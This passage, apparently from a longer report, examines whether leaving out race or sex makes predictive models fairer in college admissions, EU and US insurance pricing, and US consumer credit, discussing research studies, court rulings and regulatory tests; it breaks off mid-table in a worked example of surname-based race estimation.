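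All three simulations use separate lists for Black and white students, so only the predictor is ever blind to race. The figures therefore do not show which students a college would admit if it ignored race altogether and used a single list. The sample of Black students is also small, and the national survey mixes grades from colleges with different standards.

### When the same score means different things

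A small example shows how leaving out the group can cause such mistakes. A college knows whether each applicant's test score and school grades are high or low. Group A makes up 90% of past students. Nearly everyone in A had coaching for the test, so differences in their scores mostly reflect ability. Only some students in group B had coaching, so a high score there often reflects coaching instead, and school grades are the better guide to ability. The four possible combinations of score and grades are equally common in both groups.

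| Record | Actual college average, A | Actual college average, B | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| Only test high | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.06 |
| Only school grades high | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.74 |
| Both high | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.30 |

The blind model uses one set of weights for everyone, and these are close to the right weights for A because most of the data comes from A. Suppose the college admits everyone with a predicted average of at least 3.0. Among members of B who have either a high test score or high school grades that are strong, but not both, the blind model admits those with the high test score and rejects those with the strong grades. An aware model does the reverse. Both models admit half of B and exactly the same members of A, but the admitted members of B average 3.0 with the blind model and 3.2 with the aware one. A college that limits how many weak students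 it takes will reach its limit sooner with the blind model, so it can admit fewer people from B.

This example has no proxy effect. The groups have the same average outcome and the same mix of records, so a constant added for members of B would be zero, and estimate-then-average would give exactly the blind model's predictions. To predict better than the blind model, the aware model needs separate weights on the test score and school grades for each group.

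Leaving out a protected attribute can also reduce the number of people chosen from a group. *Ignorance isn't bliss*, by Reid and O'Callaghan for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, demonstrates this with simulated data on job applicants. About two thirds of the applicants were men, and the employer had hired roughly 20% of applicants in the past. Many suitable women had less experience than suitable men. A model trained on gender and experience, the only inputs, scored men lower, which offset this difference. Women made up 27% of the people it selected. When the model was retrained without gender, women's share fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%.

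Accuracy means little here because a model that rejected everyone would be correct about 80% of the time. The fall in women's share is more informative, but it follows from a pattern that Reid and O'Callaghan built into the data. They acknowledge that removing a protected attribute makes outcomes more equal in some datasets and less equal in others.

### Predict first, then set cut-offs

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should affect how a college uses its predictions and should leave the predictions themselves alone. To see why, suppose that a college values the expected grades of each student it admits and adds a bonus k for each member of an under-represented group B. Its value for an applicant with record x and group g is then

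value = expected grades given x and g + k (if g is B)

For a class of fixed size, the college does best by admitting the applicants with the highest values. This sets a cut-off on the first term of t for applicants outside B and t − k for members of B. A college that cares more about diversity chooses a larger k, which changes the cut-offs but not the first term. The first term should always be the most accurate prediction available, using race if that improves accuracy, because a worse prediction makes it harder to tell which members of B will do well.

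Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a general version of this result for a decision maker who shares society's goals, and show that it holds even when the recorded outcome is biased. For instance, if performance reviews understate the work of employees from group B, an employer can still use the reviews to rank people within B and set a lower cut-off for that group.

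A lower cut-off corrects an error that affects everyone in B equally. But if reviewers underrate only some members of B, the ranking within B is wrong too, and to correct it the employer has to know whom they underrated and by how much. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' neighbourhood example is of this kind, because the court had no such correction.

The argument also depends on judging fairness purely by who gets in. It does not address the objection that treating two applicants with identical records differently is wrong in itself. And it assumes that the college may lawfully apply different cut-offs to different groups.

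Rambachan and colleagues then drop the assumption that the decision maker shares society's goals. In their second model, private firms do the hiring and some of them prefer not to hire from B, but the regulator cannot tell which. Every additional input the regulator permits helps honest firms predict productivity, but it also gives the others another way to screen out B. The regulator's best response is a set of rules much like those on disparate treatment and disparate impact. If firms have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, however, the regulator can see which inputs predict productivity and should allow all of them. Rambachan and colleagues assume here that the groups are equally productive once the other inputs are known, which leaves out cases where race itself would improve the prediction.

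### The same balance without the group

A college that cannot set group cut-offs might instead train a blind model to admit the groups at similar rates. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is never more accurate than group cut-offs. The most accurate rule accepts everyone who is more likely than not to be suitable. Reversing the decision on a person whose probability of being suitable is p lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is 0 when p is 50% and 0.8 when p is 90%. The way to narrow the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to reverse the closest decisions, accepting the best of the rejected applicants in the disadvantaged group and rejecting the weakest of the accepted applicants in the other. This is the same as moving each group's cut-off, so the order within each group doesn't change and nobody in the disadvantaged group has to lose a place.

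A blind model does not have the information to do this, so it has to favour traits that are more common in the disadvantaged group, such as long hair in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation. They looked for the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. The faculty had approved men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The applicants' other data, such as country of origin, fields of interest and test scores, predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

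An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. A method that uses gender in training but not in scoring raised this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and close to 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The method that did not use gender in scoring turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of the 43 were women whose records resembled those of men, and many of the students who gained a place were men whose records resembled those of women.

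Some of this shortfall came from the particular method, which uses an approximation. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, work out what the best possible method would do. They look for the predictor f that minimises

average of (f(x) − most accurate prediction)² + λ · (gap between the groups' predictions)

A larger λ forces a smaller gap. When group membership is unavailable in scoring, the solution needs two numbers for each person. One is the most accurate blind prediction, and the other measures how strongly the record points to one of the groups:

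Δ(x) = P(group 1 given x) / P(group 1) − P(group 2 given x) / P(group 2)

If a record gives no information about group membership, Δ is zero and the method leaves the prediction unchanged. The further Δ is from zero, the more the method tends to move the prediction, because the same loss of accuracy closes more of the gap. Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher had shown that the best blind predictor infers the group in this way when the gap must be zero. Generali Lince and colleagues extend the result to corrections that only partly close the gap.

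Better algorithms will therefore not remove the reordering that Lipton and colleagues found. Two applicants with the same predicted grades can receive different adjustments because one has a record more typical of their group. But the loss of accuracy can be small. Generali Lince and colleagues used the records of 20,649 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades for white and non-white students. Their blind method was nearly as accurate as one with access to race. A common shortcut, which guesses each student's race and then applies the correction designed for known race, did worse.

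The measure of the gap also affects whose predictions change when it is closed. If the measure depends on how far apart the groups' predictions are, the best method changes everyone's prediction a little. If it counts only how many people have predictions with no match in the other group, the best method makes some people's predictions identical and leaves others unchanged, including those at the extremes.

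### An aware model with a single cut-off

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend combining a predictor that uses protected attributes with separate cut-offs for each group. An organisation that adopts only the predictor may widen the gap between groups. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, tested this on US census data and Swiss employment records, using the same 50% cut-off for everybody. Removing sex, race or citizenship reduced the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%, depending on the dataset and the type of model. The loss of accuracy was always below 1%.

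They trace part of the effect to logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up a person's inputs, including a fixed amount for group membership, and converts the total to a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, so the fixed amount changes the probability most for people near the cut-off. A group term that raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise one of 50% to 68%.

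Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with a model that uses education and sex to predict which New Yorkers earn at least $50,000 a year. The model predicted that men with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, earned that much, but it predicted the same for women only if they had a master's degree. Without sex as an input, the model used the same standard for both, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

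With a single cut-off, the effect of removing a protected attribute depends largely on whether the model uses it to raise or lower a group's scores. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation, the aware model favoured women over men with the same experience, so removing gender hurt women. In the New York income data, the aware model lowered women's scores, so removing sex helped them. Black defendants in the bail study were in the same position as these women. These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because they use the aware predictor to rank people within each group and decide separately how many to admit from each.

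### *Ricci* and *Students for Fair Admissions*

US law now largely rules out their approach. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned New Haven's firefighters, an employer that has seen a test's results may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence for thinking that it would otherwise be liable. A gap in pass rates is not enough. The Court added that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

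In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Supreme Court held that the admissions programmes at Harvard and North Carolina violated the guarantee of equal protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends that guarantee to private colleges that accept federal money. The majority found the colleges' goals too vague for a court to assess. It also objected that the programmes counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. A college may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as it judges each applicant as an individual. It may not use essays or other means to restore the system that the Court struck down.

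After this ruling, a college cannot set cut-offs by race. It also cannot safely use an aware predictor with a single cut-off, because two applicants with identical records would receive different scores because of their race. The law is less clear on models that use race only in fitting. The Court's warning about indirect means is a particular problem for the blind models that Lipton and colleagues studied, since designers train these models to reach a chosen balance through proxies. Estimate-then-average is easier to defend because it has no such target.

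Legal scholars already disagreed about race-conscious design before the ruling. Jason Bent defended it as a lawful form of affirmative action, as did Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, but *Students for Fair Admissions* has badly weakened that defence. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that they were wrong to start from affirmative action. The heavy burden of justification in affirmative action cases applies only to practices that treat people differently by race, and in her view much race-conscious design does not do this. For example, an employer who recruits more widely to attract a more diverse pool of applicants is aware of race, but courts have not regarded this as discrimination.

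Kim's main argument is that no single model is the correct baseline for comparison. Designers have to choose the data, the outcome and the inputs, and different choices can produce models that predict equally well but give different results for individuals. A white applicant who would have been admitted under an earlier version therefore cannot claim that the redesign took away something he was entitled to. Kim concludes that designers may use race to find gaps in their data or to reconsider which outcome they predict. She regards some other methods as probably unlawful and the use of race in scoring as a grey area.

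There is some evidence that the choice among models is this open. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) reports the results of repeatedly retraining an applicant-ranking model on random resamples of the same data. Under any given policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%. Removing race made the rankings more arbitrary for most applicants.

*Students for Fair Admissions* did not concern algorithms, and Kim's argument does not rely on the doctrine it overturned. Her defence of using race in scoring will be hard to sustain in admissions, but her case for considering race when designing a model is stronger. That case is most open to legal challenge when a college compares several equally accurate models and picks the one that admits the racial mix it wants. A court could call that indirectly choosing applicants by race, even though the model does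 not use race to score them.

### Evidence on race-blind admissions

In *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) estimate how colleges weighed race and other factors between 2012 and 2020. They find that policies on race and admission tests have less effect on the diversity and academic merit of admitted students at less selective colleges.

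Leaving out race may make little difference to predictions of college grades. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, published by the testing company ACT, Sanchez (2025) used logistic regression to predict which of 4,711 students would average at least a C in their first year. The students had finished high school in 2021 and enrolled at ten public colleges in one southern state. Models with and without race performed similarly on five measures of fairness between groups. They differed most clearly for students who did not reach a C. Among these students, the model with race was much less likely to wrongly predict success for Black students than for white students, and removing race brought this difference within the four-fifths threshold.

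This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. Sanchez's model with race adds a constant for each group and gives test scores and school grades the same weights for everyone, so it could not detect the kind of difference in the worked example above. His test sample also included only 173 Black students. The students in his data and in Sirolly and colleagues' data applied before the ruling, so neither study measures how colleges and applicants have adapted to it.

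Sanchez considered separate cut-offs by race, sex and family income but decided against them. He thought cut-offs by race might conflict with the ruling, and any group cut-offs would be hard to justify to the public.

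## Insurance pricing without sex or race

An insurer bases each customer's premium on a prediction of what their claims will cost, so every change in the model's weights raises some customers' premiums and lowers others'. When a court or a college compares a score with a cut-off, a small change in the score matters only to people near the cut-off. Sex was long a useful input to insurers' models. Young men, for example, have more than their share of road accidents, and insurers charged them more for car insurance.

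### The *Test-Achats* ruling

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' premiums or benefits under new insurance contracts. It let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state granted this exemption for life insurance.

The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

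The directive's stated purpose in insurance was to have the same premiums for men and women, and it described the states' option as an exemption from that rule. The Court concluded that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, and that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose and was incompatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. This reasoning did not depend on the quality of the statistics, so an insurer can't justify charging men more by proving that they cost more to insure.

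The argument relied on the premise of this directive, so it did not extend to other protected attributes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may still use age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in this area. Insurers could also keep the old prices on existing contracts.

The Commission still allows insurers to collect and keep data on sex. They may use it to set reserves, to price the portfolio as a whole and to interpret medical information, since a family history of breast cancer means something different for a woman than for a man. They may also aim advertising at one sex to change their mix of customers. But they may not charge a man and a woman different prices for the same policy because of their sex.

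The guidelines also allow insurers to use a proxy, meaning an input that correlates with sex, if it is a "true risk factor" in its own right. In car insurance, engine size qualifies even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but the driver's height and weight do not. The test covers only whether an input may be used, so if leaving out sex inflates the model's weight on engine size, the insurer may still charge the inflated amount.

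### Men's and women's premiums after the ban

The early figures come mostly from British price-comparison sites. One month after the ban, Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers and found that average car premiums had risen 8% for women and fallen 6% for men. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 had risen 50%. The gap between men's and women's premiums had narrowed from 14% to 2%.

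A comparison over a longer period gave quite different results. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites an analysis by another comparison site, GoCompare, of seven million quotes. Between November 2012 and November 2013, women's premiums fell by £59, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. Gil-Bazo used these figures to dispute a British minister's claim that the Court had raised the price of insurance for women. But GoCompare also reported a fall of £146 for men and women overall. If that is an average, men's premiums fell much further than women's, as one would expect if the ban had shifted costs from men to women while prices in general were falling.

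The European Commission reviewed the evidence from other countries in a report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)190* (2015). In Sweden, car insurance became about 10% more expensive for young women and correspondingly cheaper for young men. In Italy, young women had paid 18% less than young men, but their premiums then rose by up to 18% while young men's fell by 10%. The typical increase can't have been 18%, because a rise that large for every young woman would have left young women paying more than young men.

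In some other types of insurance, men's premiums rose and women's fell. The Commission judged the overall effect on prices insignificant or moderate, but acknowledged it had no precise evidence. The ban was barely two years old, and insurers had changed their products and adapted to other new rules over the same period. One-off compliance costs came to about €14 million in Spain and €7.7 million in the Netherlands.

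The British gap later widened again. Figures from the comparison site Confused.com, cited by the driving-course company PassMeFast, show that men paid up to £121 more than women in December 2011, £27 more in March 2013 and £121 more in June 2017. *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules* (2017) reports that a rival site, Compare the Market, also recorded a growing gap. The average policy there cost £592 for men and £494 for women in January 2013, and £821 and £649 in the summer of 2017. The sites' figures for the gap in early 2013 differ, probably because the sites have different customers and measure prices differently. Both recorded a large gap in 2017, when insurers could not lawfully set prices by sex.

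### Jobs, cars and driving data

Men and women differ in other things that affect a premium, so a gap in average premiums does not show that insurers were breaking the law. *Men pay £121 more for car insurance than women* reports an analysis by the comparison site MoneySuperMarket of nearly 15 million enquiries, in which men paid £581 on average and women £460. Men were 84% more likely to have a job with an average premium of at least £500. The extreme case was professional footballers, 96% of whom were men, who paid £2,166 a year. Men were also more than five times as likely to own a car that cost £1,000 or more to insure.

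It is harder to establish whether insurers gave these inputs more weight after the ban. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports that a premium index from the AA, a British motoring organisation, suggested that they did, with occupation as one example. The rating agency Fitch regarded occupation as a valid factor that insurers had long used. Pricing by occupation can also favour jobs held mostly by men. In a survey before the ruling, harbour pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than nurses. The Commission's report also mentions that some car insurers may have turned to telematics, devices that record how a person drives. These devices could replace sex with a direct measure of risk, but the report gives no figures for their effect on premiums.

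When an insurer refits its model without sex, the weight on occupation can increase without the insurer choosing it, because occupation acts as a proxy for sex. None of the published price surveys compares an insurer's weights with and without sex, so they can't be used to measure how large this effect was.

### Three prices

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues give a general formula for removing the proxy effect. Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, X the permitted inputs and D the protected attribute. The paper distinguishes three prices.

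The best-estimate price is the expected cost given everything the insurer knows:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

It is the most accurate price, but it charges men and women with the same X different amounts.

The unawareness price is the expected cost given only the permitted inputs, which is what a blind model estimates:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = sum over d of μ(X, d) · P(d | X)

The proxy effect comes from the weights on the right-hand side. The unawareness price is an average of the best-estimate prices for men and women, each weighted by the probability that a person with inputs X is of that sex. The insurer never has to calculate these probabilities, because they are already implicit in the claims data.

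The discrimination-free price replaces this probability with a fixed set of weights P*(d), the same for every customer:

h*(X) = sum over d of μ(X, d) · P*(d)

The simplest choice for P* is the share of men and women among all the insurer's customers. Lindholm and colleagues note that this is essentially Pope and Sydnor's estimate-then-average method. The Lindholm version works with any statistical model, including one in which an input affects men and women differently. It averages the model's predictions instead of putting an average value of D into the model.

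Their example is a small health insurer that has 589 policies and may base its prices only on whether the customer smokes. If each claim costs £1,000, the prices are as follows.

| Customer | Policies | Claims | Best-estimate price | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, smoker | 133 | 32 | £241 | £229 | £200 |
| Man, smoker | 24 | 4 | £167 | £229 | £200 |
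| Woman, non-smoker | 131 | 28 | £214 | £176 | £184 |
| Man, non-smoker | 301 | 48 | £159 | £176 | £184 |

Women make up 85% of the smokers, so the unawareness price for smokers is 85% of the women's £241 plus 15% of the men's £167, or £229. Women make up only 30% of the non-smokers, so the unawareness price for non-smokers is much closer to the men's price. The discrimination-free price weights women at 45% and men at 55% for both smokers and non-smokers, because those are their shares of all customers.

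Under the unawareness price, smokers pay £53 more than non-smokers. Smoking itself adds £27 to a woman's expected cost and £7 to a man's. The rest of the £53 is a proxy effect, because smokers in this portfolio are much more likely than non-smokers to be women, and women claim more often. The discrimination-free surcharge is £16, between the true effects for women and men.

Removing the proxy effect makes the prices less accurate. The root mean square difference between what customers pay and what they are expected to cost the insurer rises from £25 under the unawareness price to £30.

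The correction can also raise the surcharge. If women had claimed more often but smoked less than men, the unawareness price would have understated the cost of smoking, and the discrimination-free price would have included a higher surcharge. Lindholm and colleagues stress that their formula adjusts only for correlations in the portfolio and does not remedy past or present injustice.

### When ignoring sex is enough

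The unawareness price and the discrimination-free price are equal under either of the two conditions that make the proxy effect zero in a linear model. If women made up 45% of smokers and 45% of non-smokers, knowing whether a customer smoked would not help predict their sex, and both formulas would use the same weights as long as P* matched the customers' actual mix. If instead male and female smokers cost the insurer the same, and so did male and female non-smokers, the choice of weights would not affect the price. A car insurer that records driving in enough detail might come close to this second case.

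The formula can also fail to give a price. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that asks about education and has "girls' college" as one of the answers. The discrimination-free price for that answer requires the expected cost of a man who attended a girls' college, and no such men exist. The insurer could put all the weight on women, unless "boys' college" is also a possible answer. It would then have to drop the input or assume that the difference in expected cost between men and women is the same at every college, which it can't check against the data.

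### Covering the total cost

The insurer in the example expects claims of £112,000, and both the best-estimate and the unawareness prices bring in that amount. The discrimination-free prices bring in £110,770, about 1% too little.

The shortfall arises because women are overrepresented among smokers, where being a woman adds more to the cost. Women cost £74 more than men among smokers and £54 more among non-smokers. If women made up 45% of each group, there would be about 63 fewer women among the smokers and 63 more among the non-smokers. Using the same weights for both groups ignores this, so the insurer loses 63 times the difference of about £20, or roughly £1,230. If being a woman added the same amount in both groups, the errors would cancel out.

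An insurer can make up the difference by raising every price by 1.1%, to £202 for smokers and £186 for non-smokers. Lindholm and colleagues do not think the shortfall has to be a serious problem, since insurers often use a model mainly to set prices relative to each other and fix the overall level separately. Another solution is to choose P* so that the prices add up to the right total. Here that gives women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8% and produces almost the same two prices. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) likewise calls the customers' actual mix the most natural choice for P* and gives an unbiased total as a possible reason to choose differently.

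*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a newer way to set premiums. In its example, men cost more to insure than women. The discrimination-free price stays between the best-estimate prices for men and women, but the new premium approaches the men's price as a customer's behaviour becomes riskier and eventually exceeds it.

Even a price that covers the total creates cross-subsidies. A male non-smoker in the example pays £184 and is expected to cost £159. A competitor is not allowed to offer him a lower price for being a man, but it can advertise to men and so attract more customers like him. Insurers in Spain did something similar with women after the ban, selling car policies that covered the theft of bags from the car or help for pregnant drivers. If enough men leave, the remaining customers cost more on average and premiums have to rise.

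### Why average premiums still differ

Under the best-estimate prices, women in the example pay £67 more than men on average. The difference is £23 with the unawareness price and £7 with the discrimination-free price. Some difference remains because half of the women smoke and only 7% of the men do, so any surcharge for smoking falls mainly on women. With smoking as the only input, the insurer could equalise the averages only by charging everyone the same £190, which would raise the typical distance between price and expected cost to £35.

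Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that the conflict exists even when the protected attribute has no effect of its own. They construct a portfolio in which the expected claim depends on a single permitted input, which has a correlation of only 0.1 with the protected attribute. Charging each customer the expected claim involves no proxy effect, because the attribute adds nothing once the input is known. But the price is not independent of the attribute, so it fails a rule requiring equal premium distributions between groups. It also fails equalized odds.

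To meet a rule of equal distributions, this insurer would have to stop using the input. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could keep using it. Lindholm and colleagues object that the law would then allow different companies to use different inputs for the same product, depending on who their customers are.

This is a good argument against applying such a rule to each insurer separately, but it does not settle which standard is right. A legislator might want women not to pay more for health insurance on average, whatever the reason, and the discrimination-free price does not achieve that. The name "discrimination-free" does not settle the legal question either, because Lindholm and colleagues call a proxy effect "indirect discrimination", whereas the EU legal term also requires an unjustified disadvantage to one group. They acknowledge that their adjustment may be legally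 unnecessary where there is no such disadvantage.

### Data that insurers may not hold

An insurer can fit a blind model without knowing anyone's sex or race. But to calculate the discrimination-free price, it needs each group's expected costs, so it has to collect information that it is not allowed to use to set individual premiums.

This is probably manageable for sex in the EU. The Commission's guidelines let insurers keep data on customers' sex, and a man and a woman with the same inputs pay the same discrimination-free price. However, the guidelines do not discuss using sex to correct the weight on another input.

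Ethnicity is more difficult because insurers often have incomplete records of it or none at all. They could estimate it from names and addresses, as American regulators have done in consumer credit, but that introduces errors. EU law also restricts the processing of ethnicity data, with a narrow exception for testing some AI systems for bias.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose that a trusted third party calculate the prices, so that the insurer never sees an individual's sex or race. The insurer sends the third party its customers' claims and a transformed version of their permitted inputs. The third party, which holds the protected attribute in a deliberately falsified form, fits a prediction for each group, averages the predictions using fixed weights and returns the prices.

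Falsified records can still be used to estimate group averages, even though no single record is reliable, because the errors follow a known pattern. Suppose that women cost £200 on average and men £100, that the records cover women and men in equal numbers, and that a random 20% of them show the wrong sex. The people recorded as women will then cost £180 on average and those recorded as men £120. This recorded gap of £60 is 60% of the true one (80% correct minus 20% wrong), so dividing it by 0.6 gives the true gap of £100.

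The calculation depends on the error rate. Someone who believed only 10% of the records were wrong would divide by 0.8 and get a gap of £75, and the prices would still contain part of the proxy effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore develop one method for a known rate and another for an unknown one, and study what happens when the assumed rate is wrong. More falsification protects customers better but requires more data. If half of the records were wrong, they would contain no information.

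### Testing for proxies in Colorado and New York

Some American regulators examine insurers' prices for signs of discrimination as well as forbidding certain inputs. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance based on race, sex, religion, disability and several other attributes. In 2023 the state's Division of Insurance drafted a regulation on statistical tests for life insurers that use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models to assess applicants. New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own requirements in 2024.

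The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz had given a reason for testing results in this way. They argued that proxy discrimination requires no intent. If a forbidden trait predicts cost and the insurer has no permitted input that directly measures why, a model with enough data will use other inputs as stand-ins for the trait. Banning a list of inputs won't prevent this, because the model can use stand-ins that aren't on the list.

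Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, find two different standards in the Colorado and New York tests, although neither regulator names them. The first asks whether customers of different groups pay the same once legitimate risk factors are taken into account, which Huang and Hooker call conditional demographic parity. The second asks whether a particular input is acting as a proxy. To answer it, an auditor fits two regressions to the insurer's prices:

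price = m + φ·W + γ·X + error

price = m′ + φ′·W + κ·A + γ′·X + error

W is the suspected proxy, X the legitimate factors and A the customer's group. This is the comparison of weights Tschantz describes for detecting substitution, but the outcome is the premium the insurer charges rather than the event it is trying to predict.

The auditor must then decide whether the change φ − φ′ is larger than chance would produce. According to Huang and Hooker, the usual method treats the two weights as independent estimates and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates move up and down together, and most of the uncertainty cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The correct variance is

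Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′)

Omitting the last term makes the change look far more uncertain than it is, and real proxies pass the test.

Huang and Hooker identify a related error in tests of the price gap itself. Standard formulas for the uncertainty in a regression assume that outcomes contain random noise, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same customer. The unexplained variation comes from the part of the algorithm that the auditor's simpler model doesn't capture, and it can be larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. The usual formula overstated the uncertainty for some insurers and understated it for others.

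Their audit procedure also reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes unless the data show a gap, so a small sample helps it. Under their rule, an insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is within the permitted tolerance. If the sample is too small to tell, the verdict is "insufficient information".

### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied these tests to quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data cover 34 car insurers and 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. At least half of the residents are not white in 104 of the zip codes, which Huang and Hooker call minority zip codes.

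The average quote was $482 a year in minority zip codes, 35% higher than the $356 in other zip codes. Insurers' losses per vehicle, as published by the state, were only 12% higher in minority zip codes. Huang and Hooker adjusted for these losses and for whether the zip code is in Chicago, and found that all 34 insurers still charged more in minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

Every insurer failed the test of conditional demographic parity. Huang and Hooker set two tolerances based on existing regulatory guidance. The gap between the groups could be at most 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio between them had to be at least 0.8. The insurers with the smallest gaps charged about 9% more in minority zip codes, which is well within the tolerance for the ratio, and failed only because the gap was too large.

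For the proxy test, W was the state's figure for losses per vehicle, the only risk factor in the public data. Using the usual formula, Huang and Hooker found no statistically significant change in the weight on W for any insurer. With the corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the insurer with the largest price gap, adding the minority indicator changed the weight on losses by 12.5%. This change was 1.3 standard errors from zero under the usual formula, below the 1.645 needed for significance, and 15.7 under the corrected formula.

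Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer only if the weight also changed by more than 10%. Sixteen insurers exceeded that threshold, with changes from 10.2% to 22.2%. Huang and Hooker describe the threshold as a matter of judgement. It affects the count, since at least one other insurer had a change of 9.3%.

The two tests are less independent than they look. By the omitted-variable formula, the change in the weight on losses equals the price gap κ multiplied by the slope of minority status on losses across zip codes. That slope, about 0.09 in Huang and Hooker's results, is the same for every insurer because they all gave quotes for the same 923 zip codes. An insurer with a clear price gap must therefore also show a clear change in the weight, which is good evidence that the result of no clear change under the usual formula was wrong. But the same relationship means that the 16 flags identify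 insurers whose price gap is large relative to the weight their prices give to local losses, and so are not separate evidence of discrimination.

The zip-code data also mean that the audit can show how prices differ between neighbourhoods but not how insurers treat individuals of different races. An insurer gave this imaginary driver one quote for each zip code, whatever her race, so a white driver and a Black driver would both pay the higher price in a minority zip code and avoid it in a mostly white one.

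The zip codes also may not have had comparable risk. The loss figures are from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes are from 2017. The figures also combine all insurers, and each insurer's own customers may have had different losses. The insurance industry raised this objection to ProPublica's original analysis. Lawful rating factors that are missing from the public data might explain part of the gap. The quotes are for a single driver with excellent credit, so they can't be used to assess how insurers' use of credit scores affects minority customers. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a verdict on any company. A regulator could repeat the tests with individual policies and each insurer's own losses, but it would first need to know the customers' race.

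## Consumer credit in the United States

American lenders face a stricter version of the insurers' data problem. They may not use an applicant's race or sex in deciding on a loan, and for most loans they may not ask about either. Until 2026, federal rules also held them responsible for unjustified gaps between groups, so they had to test their models for these gaps, usually without data on applicants' race or sex.

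### What lenders may use and what they may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B details what the act requires of lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the regulation since 2011.

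Regulation B forbids lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any part of a credit decision, so they may not score applicants with a model that uses any of these as an input. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that the act makes an exception for age, which lenders may use in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they do not count old age against an applicant.

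For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, Regulation B also forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. But lenders must ask for this information when someone applies to buy or refinance a home, and most mortgage lenders report the answers to the government. Small-business loans have a separate reporting scheme, which the CFPB scaled back in May 2026. Lenders no longer report prices or reasons for denial, according to the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

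Under a narrow exception for self-tests, a lender may ask applicants their race to check its own compliance if it tells them that answering is optional. The results are privileged in court if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, but the privilege does not cover a statistical analysis of ordinary loan files. Most lenders that test their models estimate applicants' race instead of asking for it.

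### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for research on health care. It starts with the racial mix of people who have the applicant's surname, taken from census tables, and updates this using the applicant's address. By Bayes' rule,

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

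The last term is the share of a race's national population that lives in that place. The probabilities for the races are then scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents and no other groups. Forty percent of the people with the applicant's surname are Black. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood with 3,000 Black and 1,000 white residents.

| | Black | White |
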